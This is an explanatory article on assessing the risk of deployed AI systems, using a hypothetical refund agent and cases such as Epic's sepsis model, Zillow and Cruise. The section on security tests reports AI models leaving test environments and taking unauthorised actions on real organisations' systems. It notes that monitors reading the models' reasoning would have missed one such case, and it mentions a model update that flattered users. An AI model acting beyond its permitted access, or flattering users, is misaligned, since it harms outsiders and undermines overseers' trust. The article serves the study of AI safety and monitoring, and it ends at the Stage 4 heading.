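# Risk assessment for deployed AI systems: failure scenarios, monitoring, feedback loops and contingency plans

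## What does it mean to assess the risk of an AI system already in use?

Risk assessment for deployed AI systems means finding out how an AI system in everyday use could cause harm, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. It covers the model, the data feeds, software and tools around it, and the people who use and oversee it. Much of the vocabulary comes from safety engineering, which is used for aircraft and power stations. The terms for changing data come from statistics, and the terms for attacks come from computer security.

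Assessing the risk of an AI system already in use differs from assessing it before release, because the system already affects real people and its surroundings can change even if nobody changes the model. But real use also produces evidence that no test could.

### The refund system

A hypothetical online retailer receives 10,000 refund claims a day, averaging $40 each, or about $400,000 in total. About 2% of claims, or 200 a day, are fraudulent. A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) scores each claim for fraud. A language-model agent (a language model that can act through software tools) reads the customer's messages and pays claims up to $200 by itself. Fifty staff can each review 80 claims a day, or 4,000 in total, so at least 6,000 claims a day get no human review.

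The retailer confirms fraud about 60 days after the claim. In that time another 600,000 claims arrive, about 12,000 of them fraudulent. If the fraud rate doubled overnight and the system paid every extra fraudulent claim, the extra loss would reach 200 claims a day × $40 per claim × 60 days = $480,000 before the first confirmed cases showed the rise.

### Hazard, failure mode, scenario and risk

Suppose the retailer's courier changes the format of its tracking data late on a Friday. The delivery field now reaches the refund system blank, and the agent treats a blank as proof that the parcel never arrived. It pays every such claim up to $200. By Saturday some customers have noticed and are claiming refunds for parcels that did arrive. Nobody looks at the payments until Monday.

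The whole sequence is a scenario because it runs from a cause through a failure to harm, in enough detail that someone could plan for it. The failure mode is narrower. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines it as the manner in which failure occurs, and gives the example of timeout logic that times out too early. In the refund system, the failure mode is that the agent reads a missing record as non-delivery.

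Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), the manual for a hazard-analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, defines a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. Here the hazard is that the refund system pays claims without valid evidence. The handbook warns against listing component faults such as "brake failure" as hazards, because an analyst who starts from known faults easily overlooks other causes of the same state. A blank field can lead the refund system to pay without evidence, but so could a badly worded instruction to the agent.

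The definition also separates what operators can control from what they can't. In the handbook's example, engineers at a nuclear plant can't control the wind, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material. Similarly, the retailer can control whether a payment requires evidence, but not how many customers lie on a given weekend. If no customer makes a false claim that weekend, the retailer may lose nothing, but the hazard still exists.

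ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, uses "hazard" more loosely, for any potential source of harm. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. This definition has become the common one, and *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act uses it too. ISO/IEC's guide breaks the probability down further, into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the refund system, those are the share of claims that depend on tracking data, how often the courier changes its format, and how soon somebody can stop the payments. Much of the case for monitoring is that the retailer has little control over the courier's format changes but a great deal over how long a fault runs before anyone notices.

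Suppose the retailer adds a rule that halts automatic payment when more than 5% of tracking fields are blank. A fault that blanks 3% of them would not trigger the rule, nor would one that fills them with wrong dates. The risk that remains after such safeguards is called residual risk. According to ISO/IEC, every product has some, and the aim is to reduce it to a tolerable level, which depends on society's current values and on what is achievable at reasonable cost.

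An edge case is a rare input, or a rare combination of conditions, that development and testing covered poorly or not at all. An order shipped in two parcels, one delivered and one lost, might be an edge case for the agent. An edge case is not necessarily a failure, since the agent may handle it well.

An AI system can cause harm without malfunctioning. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to the habit of treating a system as safe because it does what its makers intended. Suppose a retailer allows claims only within 14 days of delivery, and a customer spends those days in hospital. The retailer's AI system refuses the claim as specified, and the customer loses money. A search for malfunctions would not find this harm.

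### How data shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build and test a model and the data the model receives in use. Data drift is distribution shift that develops over time while the system is running. X stands for the inputs, here everything the classifier receives about a claim, and Y stands for the label, here whether the claim is actually fraudulent or honest. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of each combination of the two. *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers to new conditions, defines shift as a difference in this distribution between old and new conditions, written P_old(X, Y) ≠ P_new(X, Y). The forms of shift differ in which part of the distribution changes.

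In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of each answer given the input, P(Y | X), stays the same. If the retailer starts to sell furniture, for example, claims for $150 tables become common, but a claim with given details is as likely to be fraudulent as before. The classifier may still do worse. *Shift Happens* points out that covariate shift can hurt any classifier that falls short of the best possible one, and a classifier that has processed few furniture claims probably falls short on them.

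In label shift the proportions of the right answers change, while inputs within each answer class look as before: P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) does not. Fraud might rise from 2% to 4% of claims with the fraudsters behaving exactly as they always have. One might expect a given claim to be as suspicious as it was, but it is more so. Suppose 30% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones come from accounts less than a month old. At a fraud rate of 2%, the chance that a claim from a new account is fraudulent is

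(0.02 × 0.30) / (0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 11%.

At a fraud rate of 4%, the same calculation gives 20%. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes more generally that P(Y | X) may change under label shift.

In concept drift the relation between inputs and right answers changes, and new class proportions alone do not account for it. P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) both change. Take photographs of broken goods. Suppose 60% of honest claimants send one, and image generators raise the share of fraudulent claimants who do so from 10% to 60%. With fraud still at 2%, the share of all claims with a photograph moves only from 59% to 60%. The chance that a claim with a photograph is fraudulent rises about sixfold, from 0.3% to 2%. Somebody who watched only the inputs would hardly notice. (Usage varies here. Researchers who study data streams often call any change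 at all "concept drift".)

Inputs alone may not show which form of shift has occurred. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) makes this point about covariate shift and label shift, under its own assumptions. In the new-accounts example, when fraud doubles by label shift, the share of claims from new accounts rises from 5.5% to 6.0%. A sign-up campaign could produce the same rise by covariate shift, but fraud would then be about 2.05% of claims, or 205 fraudulent claims a day instead of 400. A statistical drift test comparing old and new values of this feature would give the same result in both cases, and the retailer waits 60 days to find out which shift occurred.

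The definitions of covariate shift and label shift can overlap. If some feature perfectly separated fraudulent claims from honest ones, a rise in fraud would satisfy both definitions. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) avoids this overlap by requiring that P(X | Y) change in covariate shift.

### Drift, malfunction and exploitation

Data drift when the world changes after a system is tested, though every part of the system may still work as it did then. Drift isn't always harmful. December's claims differ from June's, for example, but the classifier may handle both. A malfunction is a fault in the system itself. Khlaaf, following a standard software-engineering vocabulary, defines a failure as the loss of a system's ability to perform a required function, or to perform it within specified limits. The agent that misreads a blank field has failed in this sense. Exploitation requires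 a person who deliberately uses a model's weaknesses to make it fail, leak information or serve the attacker. The difference between malfunction and exploitation reflects Khlaaf's distinction between safety work, which protects the surroundings from the system, and security work, which protects the system from hostile surroundings.

Real incidents don't always fit just one of these categories. Imagine that a bargain-hunting forum publishes a template for refund messages that describes a crushed parcel, mentions years as a loyal customer and politely asks for a quick decision. Within a week, 300 claims a day use it, and the agent pays them more readily than other claims. A statistician would call this drift, because the wording of the inputs has changed, and perhaps also what the wording implies about fraud. An engineer would call it a malfunction if the agent was instructed to judge claims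 by evidence but judges them by tone. It is exploitation by claimants whose parcels arrived intact, but others really did receive a crushed parcel and only wanted help with the letter.

The logs look the same in every case. The cases differ partly in the claimants' intentions, which the data do not record, and partly in labels that will not arrive for two months. Yet the right remedy depends on which case it is. Retraining the classifier can address drift but not an agent that ignores its instructions, and blocking everyone who used the template would punish honest customers.

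### Why tests before release cannot settle the matter

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is report AI 800-4 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It explains that tests before release are valuable but can't settle how risky a system is in use, because the test settings are controlled, the system's outputs vary and the context of use changes.

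A controlled test covers only the cases its designers include, so it can miss rare ones. Suppose one claim in 20,000 has an awkward combination of features. A test on 5,000 past claims has a 78% chance of containing no such claim, but a system that handles 10,000 claims a day will receive one every two days on average. A bigger test set would reduce this problem, but it would not cover kinds of claim that nobody has made yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict behaviour in the real world. It cites a medical study, covering more than 300,000 real interactions, that found some clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses from models with strong benchmark results.

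The tested system may also differ from the deployed one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how control over AI could fail, notes that a safeguard may never have been tested with the permissions and components of the real deployment. This happens, for example, when a retailer tests its agent with a dummy payment tool. Some models can also detect that they are being evaluated, as Rao and colleagues note, and may behave differently when they are not.

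*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence on variable outputs. The study tested agents built on 15 models, and each agent attempted every task five times. One set of tasks simulated customer service for an airline, including refunds and cancellations. The other consisted of 165 general tasks that required web browsing, file handling and reasoning. An agent's consistency score on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and its overall score is the average over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails on a task scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36.

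Consistency was low for all the models. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run, even though the researchers had switched off deliberate randomness wherever the model allowed it. Many models also did worse when an instruction was reworded. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely on the general tasks. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation in the customer-service test. Severe violations were rare, and the most recent models broke the rules much less often.

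These results are a poor guide to any particular agent. The customer-service set had only 26 tasks after the researchers dropped those with faulty answer keys, and they tried only one agent design per set. Another language model judged the violations, and the newest models tested date from mid-2026. The results do give reason to doubt that an agent that succeeds once will succeed dependably. If the refund agent handles a type of claim correctly nine times in ten, it has a 90% chance of passing one test on it but a 59% chance of passing five in a row.

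Even a perfect test result describes the system only on the day of the test, because the system and its context can change afterwards. Retailers, for example, change couriers and return policies, and vendors update the underlying models. Participants in NIST's workshops said that rapid vendor releases are themselves an obstacle to monitoring.

### What NIST AI 800-4 found

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published the report in March 2026. The center had held three workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 specialists from federal agencies, one with 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and one with 157 attendees. (These add up to 216, though the report gives a total of over 250.) Its staff also reviewed 87 papers, none later than June 2025. They derived six categories of monitoring from the workshop notes and the papers. The table below applies these categories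 to the refund system.

| Category | Question in the report | Something the retailer could measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of paid claims that later prove fraudulent |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Failed calls to the payment tool |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | How often reviewers accept a score without opening the claim |
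| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Messages that try to give the agent orders |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Refusals that breach consumer law |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups lose valid claims more often |

The most basic gap Rao and colleagues describe is the lack of trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods and tools. One participant said it was often unclear "what exactly to monitor and how", and another said nobody knew what the plan was once an anomaly turned up. Organisations share little information about incidents. Those that build on someone else's model can see little of its inner workings or training data, and the model's developer may not know how they use it. There are also no agreed performance baselines or thresholds for action when a system departs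 from them. There is little research on how people and AI systems influence each other over time.

Other problems are familiar but hard to overcome. True labels come late, cost a lot or never arrive, and the refund system's 60-day wait is a mild case. Drift is hard to detect. Records are scattered across separate infrastructure, monitoring can intrude on users' privacy, and organisations struggle to pay for it or to hire people who can do it. How often to monitor also remains an open question, and one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?"

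These findings are evidence about what practitioners find difficult. The report does not test any monitoring method, and its counts show how often a subject came up, not how much it matters. Human factors, for example, took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest that the subject may be underexplored, but the difference may also just reflect who came to the workshops.

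Monitoring is one stage of a cycle. An organisation foresees failures, estimates how likely and how bad they are, monitors for signs of them and responds when the signs appear. What it learns from the outcome changes what it foresees next time. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the safety case for frontier AI, describes risk management in safety engineering as an iterative process that continues throughout a system's life. For the refund system, a cycle that relies on confirmed fraud takes at least two months.

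## How have deployed AI systems failed in practice?

Hospitals, a property company, a robotaxi operator and several AI developers have each relied on a false assumption about an AI system. They discovered the error in very different ways, which strongly affected how long the problems lasted.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose medical-records software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic developed it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals installed it, assuming it would work about as well on their patients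 as Epic reported.

Epic's documents put the AUC (area under the curve) of its sepsis prediction model between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of those, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, but only about one in eight of those stays involved sepsis.

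Doctors had already caught most of the cases that the model flagged. Only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each one the alert could have helped.

Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported Epic's objection that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Epic also said the researchers' alert threshold suited a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts but missed even more cases. It could not have raised the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

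Some of the gap arose because Epic had used billing codes to define which patients had sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but said that billing codes alone are an imprecise definition and not the one that matters to patients.

The model also seems to have relied on signs in the records that doctors already suspected sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients. When the researchers used scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. That fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture,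 a test for infection in the blood. The model looked accurate mainly when a doctor already suspected sepsis and had little use for a warning.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared patient numbers and sepsis alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases. The number of patients fell by 35%, partly because hospitals cancelled elective surgery, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan's hospital paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many. The researchers did not check how many alerts were correct, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so the extra alerts do not prove that the model had become less accurate. But the increase shows that a distribution shift, in this case a change in the mix of patients,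 can overload staff before anyone knows whether accuracy has changed.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. But the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, so a setting that works in one hospital may fail in another. At those thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. More than 100 organisations still used the original version in August 2025.

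The new version's measured performance still depends on how researchers define sepsis and score the predictions. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran it on 198,494 encounters in a Massachusetts health system without showing staff the scores. Its AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three established definitions of sepsis. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested an untuned copy in three hospitals near Boston. Its AUC was 0.86 when they used the peak score from each hospital stay, but 0.62 when they evaluated it hour by hour, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly figures are closer to what a nurse on the ward experiences, though they depend on the time window the researchers chose.

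None of these studies measured how many patients came to harm. What they did measure was missed cases and wasted attention.

### Zillow's home-buying programme

Zillow, a US property website, began buying houses in 2018 through a programme called Zillow Offers. It made owners cash offers, then renovated and resold the houses. To make money, the company had to predict each house's sale price months ahead, and it told investors that its long experience with pricing algorithms gave it an advantage.

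In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, Michigan Public (2021) reported. On 2 November Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying programme and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. Despite the closure, it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the following quarter, mainly on homes it was already under contract to buy.

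Zillow Group said on its earnings call that it had aimed to keep the error within 2 percentage points either way, but it swung from 5.76 points above in the second quarter to an expected 5 to 7 points below in the fourth. The chief executive, Rich Barton, called the error rate "far more volatile than we thought possible", according to Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021). The second-quarter error was also nearly three times the target, but it was in Zillow's favour, so a company that watches only for losses would treat it as good news.

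Zillow had the same problem of late labels as the refund system, but on a larger scale. It could check an offer against the house's sale price only after renovating and selling the house. Because Zillow was buying three houses for every one it sold, it did not yet have sale prices for most of its recent offers.

The model's share of the blame is disputed. Investors sued Zillow, and *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024) sets out their account. They alleged that Zillow started a programme called "Project Ketchup" to catch up with its competitors, in which managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%. That would be $28,000 on a $400,000 house, the average price in Zillow's plan to sell about 7,000 houses for roughly $2.8 billion. The investors also alleged that Zillow cut contractors' pay and the scope of their work, so that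 contractors turned down jobs and unrenovated houses piled up.

The court recounted these allegations without deciding whether they were true. But Zillow itself also gave causes other than the model. When it paused purchases in October 2021, it blamed a renovation backlog and a shortage of capacity. Two weeks later it mainly blamed forecasting but still mentioned the backlog. In October 2026 Zillow agreed to pay investors $212.5 million, subject to court approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). The settlement does not establish whether the investors were right. If they were, an engineer who checked only the algorithm's prices would have missed part of the cause, because Zillow was paying different prices.

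### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after minor collisions so that they would not block traffic, which is a sensible fallback if nobody is under the car. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. In the terms of the *STPA Handbook*, the hazard was that the car could move while a person was beneath it. Misclassifying the impact was one way this could happen, and the car then injured the person further by pulling over.

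The second failure was by Cruise employees, who knew about the dragging by the next morning, when the company began to meet regulators. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to show regulators a video of the crash, which connection problems interrupted in some meetings, but had not told them about the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and said the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

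California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country two days later. It recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a collision. The federal road-safety regulator later imposed a separate $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The crash wasn't the only reason, but the concealment had made things worse by giving regulators less reason to trust what Cruise told them about the rest of its fleet.

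### Security tests that reached real companies

In 2026 several AI developers made a false assumption about their tests. Anthropic was testing how well its Claude models could carry out cyberattacks. In each exercise a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but it did, and it entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic was testing these models before release, but an agent with internet access can harm outsiders even during a test.

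Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments. Neither company knew about it. The models also ran without the cyberattack safeguards that released versions have, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. In one incident, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model's actions affected 15 outside systems.

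Anthropic began looking for similar incidents in its own tests only because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It managed to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

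The search had missed some runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found them in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator. The missed runs contained a fourth incident, from January, which had sat unnoticed in the company's records for about seven months. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

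Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had described the real internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and were reckless in pursuing their tasks. It said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their statements.

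The strongest evidence for the revised view comes from reruns of the most worrying incident, which involved a model called Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's researchers restarted the incident from points partway through and edited what the model could see. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models always correctly described the task as a simulation before they acted.

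Both explanations may be true. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorised actions. Isolation would have removed the opportunity for such actions in Anthropic's tests, but it would not have made the model more careful.

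Since then Anthropic has tightened its monitoring, secured its test environments and set requirements for outside partners. It also checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. New monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the target as simulated. All of this is Anthropic's own account of its failure, although METR has agreed to investigate with access to records and staff.

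Other companies had similar incidents. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model breached an outside company's systems during a security test. In September, *The Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

### What incident records can show

Four cases are too few to show which failures are common, but several organisations keep larger collections. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, analysed 169 incidents reported in the media between 1988 and 2021. Its main finding was that 95% were unintentional, meaning that no attacker was involved (Brennen, 2026, *AI Incident Response Guidebook*). The unintentional failures included data drift, discrimination and user error.

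That leaves only about eight incidents with an attacker. Their share of the total, about 5%, is a poor measure of the risk from attacks. Attackers usually try to stay hidden, and someone who copies a model or tampers with its training data may leave no visible failure for a journalist to report. The data also end before language-model agents came into wide use. Finally, a count ignores the size of each incident. The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, in which the thieves hijacked an AI tool, would count as one incident, the same as a single wrongly refused refund.

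Anyone can submit reports, mostly news articles, to the public AI Incident Database, where editors review them. The database counted 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor finds and groups news stories automatically. It can cover far more articles than editors could read, but its count depends on what news outlets publish and how the software groups the stories.

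Neither collection is enough to calculate a failure rate. Suppose people use AI systems N times in a year, a share p of those uses fail, and a share r of the failures are recorded. The record then contains N × p × r incidents, and p can't be worked out from that total alone. Recorded incidents rose by 55%, from 233 to 362. If use of AI doubled over the same year and the press covered the same share of failures, then failures per use fell by about 22%. They fell by the same amount if use stayed level and that share doubled. If both stayed level, failures per use rose by 55%.

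The share r also varies greatly between kinds of failure. A car that drags a pedestrian in San Francisco will make the news. The refund system could wrongly refuse a thousand $40 claims without any press coverage, and the customers might never learn that they had the same problem. Researchers found the sepsis model's failure only by comparing thousands of scores with what happened to the patients, because there was no single event to report. Even a famous failure is hard to count. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 because it flattered users, which could be counted as one incident or millions.

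Estimating a failure rate requires counting the uses that went well too. Wong, Otles and colleagues had the records of every stay, so they could calculate that the sepsis model missed 67% of cases. Anthropic's July review found six runs with unauthorised access among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, though the search later proved incomplete. Legal duties to report incidents can increase the share of failures that are recorded, but to estimate a rate, a regulator would still need to know how often people use each system.

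A single well-documented incident can show that a failure is possible and how it happens. After one case of a pedestrian ending up under a driverless car, engineers can see that the car should check for this before it pulls over, even if they don't know how often it happens.

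## How can failures be imagined before they happen?

Cruise's engineers could have asked, before any crash, when it would be dangerous for a car to pull over. Once someone had asked, they could easily have answered that it is dangerous when somebody is underneath the car. Thinking of the right questions about a system with many parts is harder, and safety engineers have developed several procedures for doing so. All of them can be done on paper, so an organisation can use them before release or at any time afterwards.

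### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) produces a table with a row for each way each part can fail. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, describe five steps. The analysts divide the system into parts and write down what each part is for. They work out how each part could fail, why, and with what effect. Then they score the failure modes so that they can rank them, and choose countermeasures. One complete row for the refund system might look like this, turned on its side:

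| Column | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Part | The refund agent |
| Function | Decide from the courier's tracking data whether a parcel arrived |
| Failure mode | Reads a missing record as non-delivery |
| Cause | The courier changes its data format, and the agent's instructions do not mention blank fields |
| Effect on the next part | The payment tool receives orders to pay claims that have no evidence behind them |
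| Effect on the whole system | The retailer pays every non-delivery claim up to $200, true or false |
| Present means of detection | Staff look at the payments on Monday |
| Scores out of 5 | Severity 4, likelihood 3, difficulty of detection 4 |
| Countermeasure | The agent treats a blank as "unknown" and sends the claim to a reviewer |

The method is useful mainly because it makes people think about the dull parts of a system. People rarely discuss the tracking feed, but an analyst who has to fill in a row for it must name a failure mode, and one of the first to come to mind is a blank field in the feed's data.

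Its main limitation, according to Sulaman and colleagues, is that it considers only a single cause of each effect. For example, the countermeasure in the table relies on the retailer's staff, who can review 4,000 claims a day. If the courier's fault blanks the field in 5,000 claims a day, the queue grows by at least 1,000 a day, and honest customers wait increasingly long for their money. This happens without any failure by the agent, which correctly passes on unclear claims, or by the reviewers, who work at full speed.

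### Fault trees

To build a fault tree, an analyst starts with an unwanted event, writes beneath it the events that could cause it, and repeats this for each cause until the remaining events need no further explanation. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur together, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports that Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s to analyse the Minuteman missile.

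Here is a small tree for the refund system:

- The retailer pays more than $50,000 in unfounded refunds in one weekend. This requires A AND B AND C.
  - A. The agent pays claims without valid evidence. This requires A1 OR A2.
    - A1. The tracking field is blank AND the agent treats a blank as non-delivery.
    - A2. A badly worded instruction tells the agent to take the customer's word.
  - B. Many customers claim for parcels that arrived.
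  - C. The payments continue all weekend. This requires C1 OR C2.
    - C1. No alarm covers weekend payments.
    - C2. An alarm sounds, but nobody on duty has permission to stop the payments.

The analyst then looks for the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the top event. This tree has four, because either cause of A can combine with either cause of C. All four contain B, which the retailer can't control, but they also contain C1 or C2, so a weekend alarm and a person with permission to act on it would prevent all four combinations, as well as any that begin with a cause of A the analyst forgot.

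According to a presentation from AVIATE (2024), an aviation research centre at the University of Illinois, fault trees and FMEA both assume that component failures cause losses, that the failures are independent, and that they occur at random. Branches A and B of this tree are not independent, because customers make false claims after they notice that the agent pays them. Multiplying the two probabilities as if they were unrelated would give a figure that is far too low.

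### Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for systems in which accidents can happen without anything breaking. In this four-stage analysis, the analyst treats safety as a problem of control, asking who or what can act on the system and what they need to know to act safely. In *STPA Primer*, Leveson (2013) argues that this reveals more causes of accidents than traditional methods do, and that many of these causes involve no failure.

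#### Stage 1: losses and hazards

The analyst begins with losses, which are outcomes that the people affected would find unacceptable. For the refund system, these include the retailer paying money it doesn't owe and honest customers not getting money they are owed. Losses need not be physical or financial. *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) applies STPA to an AI system that shortlists job applicants, and includes loss of fairness among the losses.

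The analyst next identifies the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to those losses. For example, the refund system might pay claims without valid evidence, or it might refuse or delay valid claims. The analyst then restates each hazard as a constraint that forbids it, such as "the refund system must not pay a claim without valid evidence".

#### Stage 2: the control structure

The analyst draws a diagram of controllers, the actions they can take and the feedback they receive. In the refund system, managers set the agent's rules and can halt automatic payments. The agent sends commands to the payment tool, and reviewers can overrule the agent. The agent receives tracking data, customers' messages and the classifier's fraud scores as feedback. Managers get payment totals each day and learn of confirmed fraud after 60 days.

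Just drawing the diagram can reveal problems. Holthaus writes in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that most software developers design the control path thoughtfully but spend less time, if any, on the feedback path. A typical diagram at Google has 10 to 15 boxes, but in one with only four, the team immediately saw that a controller lacked the information it needed to make decisions.

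Missing feedback caused a serious outage at Google in 2021. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (SRE is site reliability engineering), published by the computing association USENIX, describes a program that reduced the computing resources reserved for any service that seemed not to need them. The program received usage figures for one critical service that were far too low, so it scheduled a cut. The cut was delayed for several weeks so that somebody could step in if it was wrong, but nobody was told it was pending. The system remained in a hazardous state for those weeks, until the cut took effect and caused the outage.

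#### Stage 3: unsafe control actions

A control action can be unsafe in four ways, and the analyst checks every action in the diagram for each one. The table shows this analysis for two actions in the refund system.

| Way of being unsafe | The agent pays a claim | A manager halts automatic payments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody takes the action | The agent does not pay a valid claim | The manager does not halt payments while the agent pays without evidence |
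| Somebody takes it when it is unsafe | The agent pays a claim without valid evidence | The manager halts payments when nothing is wrong, and valid claims pile up |
| Wrong time or order | The agent pays before the delivery records are up to date | The manager halts payments on Monday, after a weekend of losses |
| Stops too soon or lasts too long | Does not apply, because a payment happens all at once | The manager lifts the halt before the courier repairs its feed, or long afterwards |

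#### Stage 4: loss scenarios

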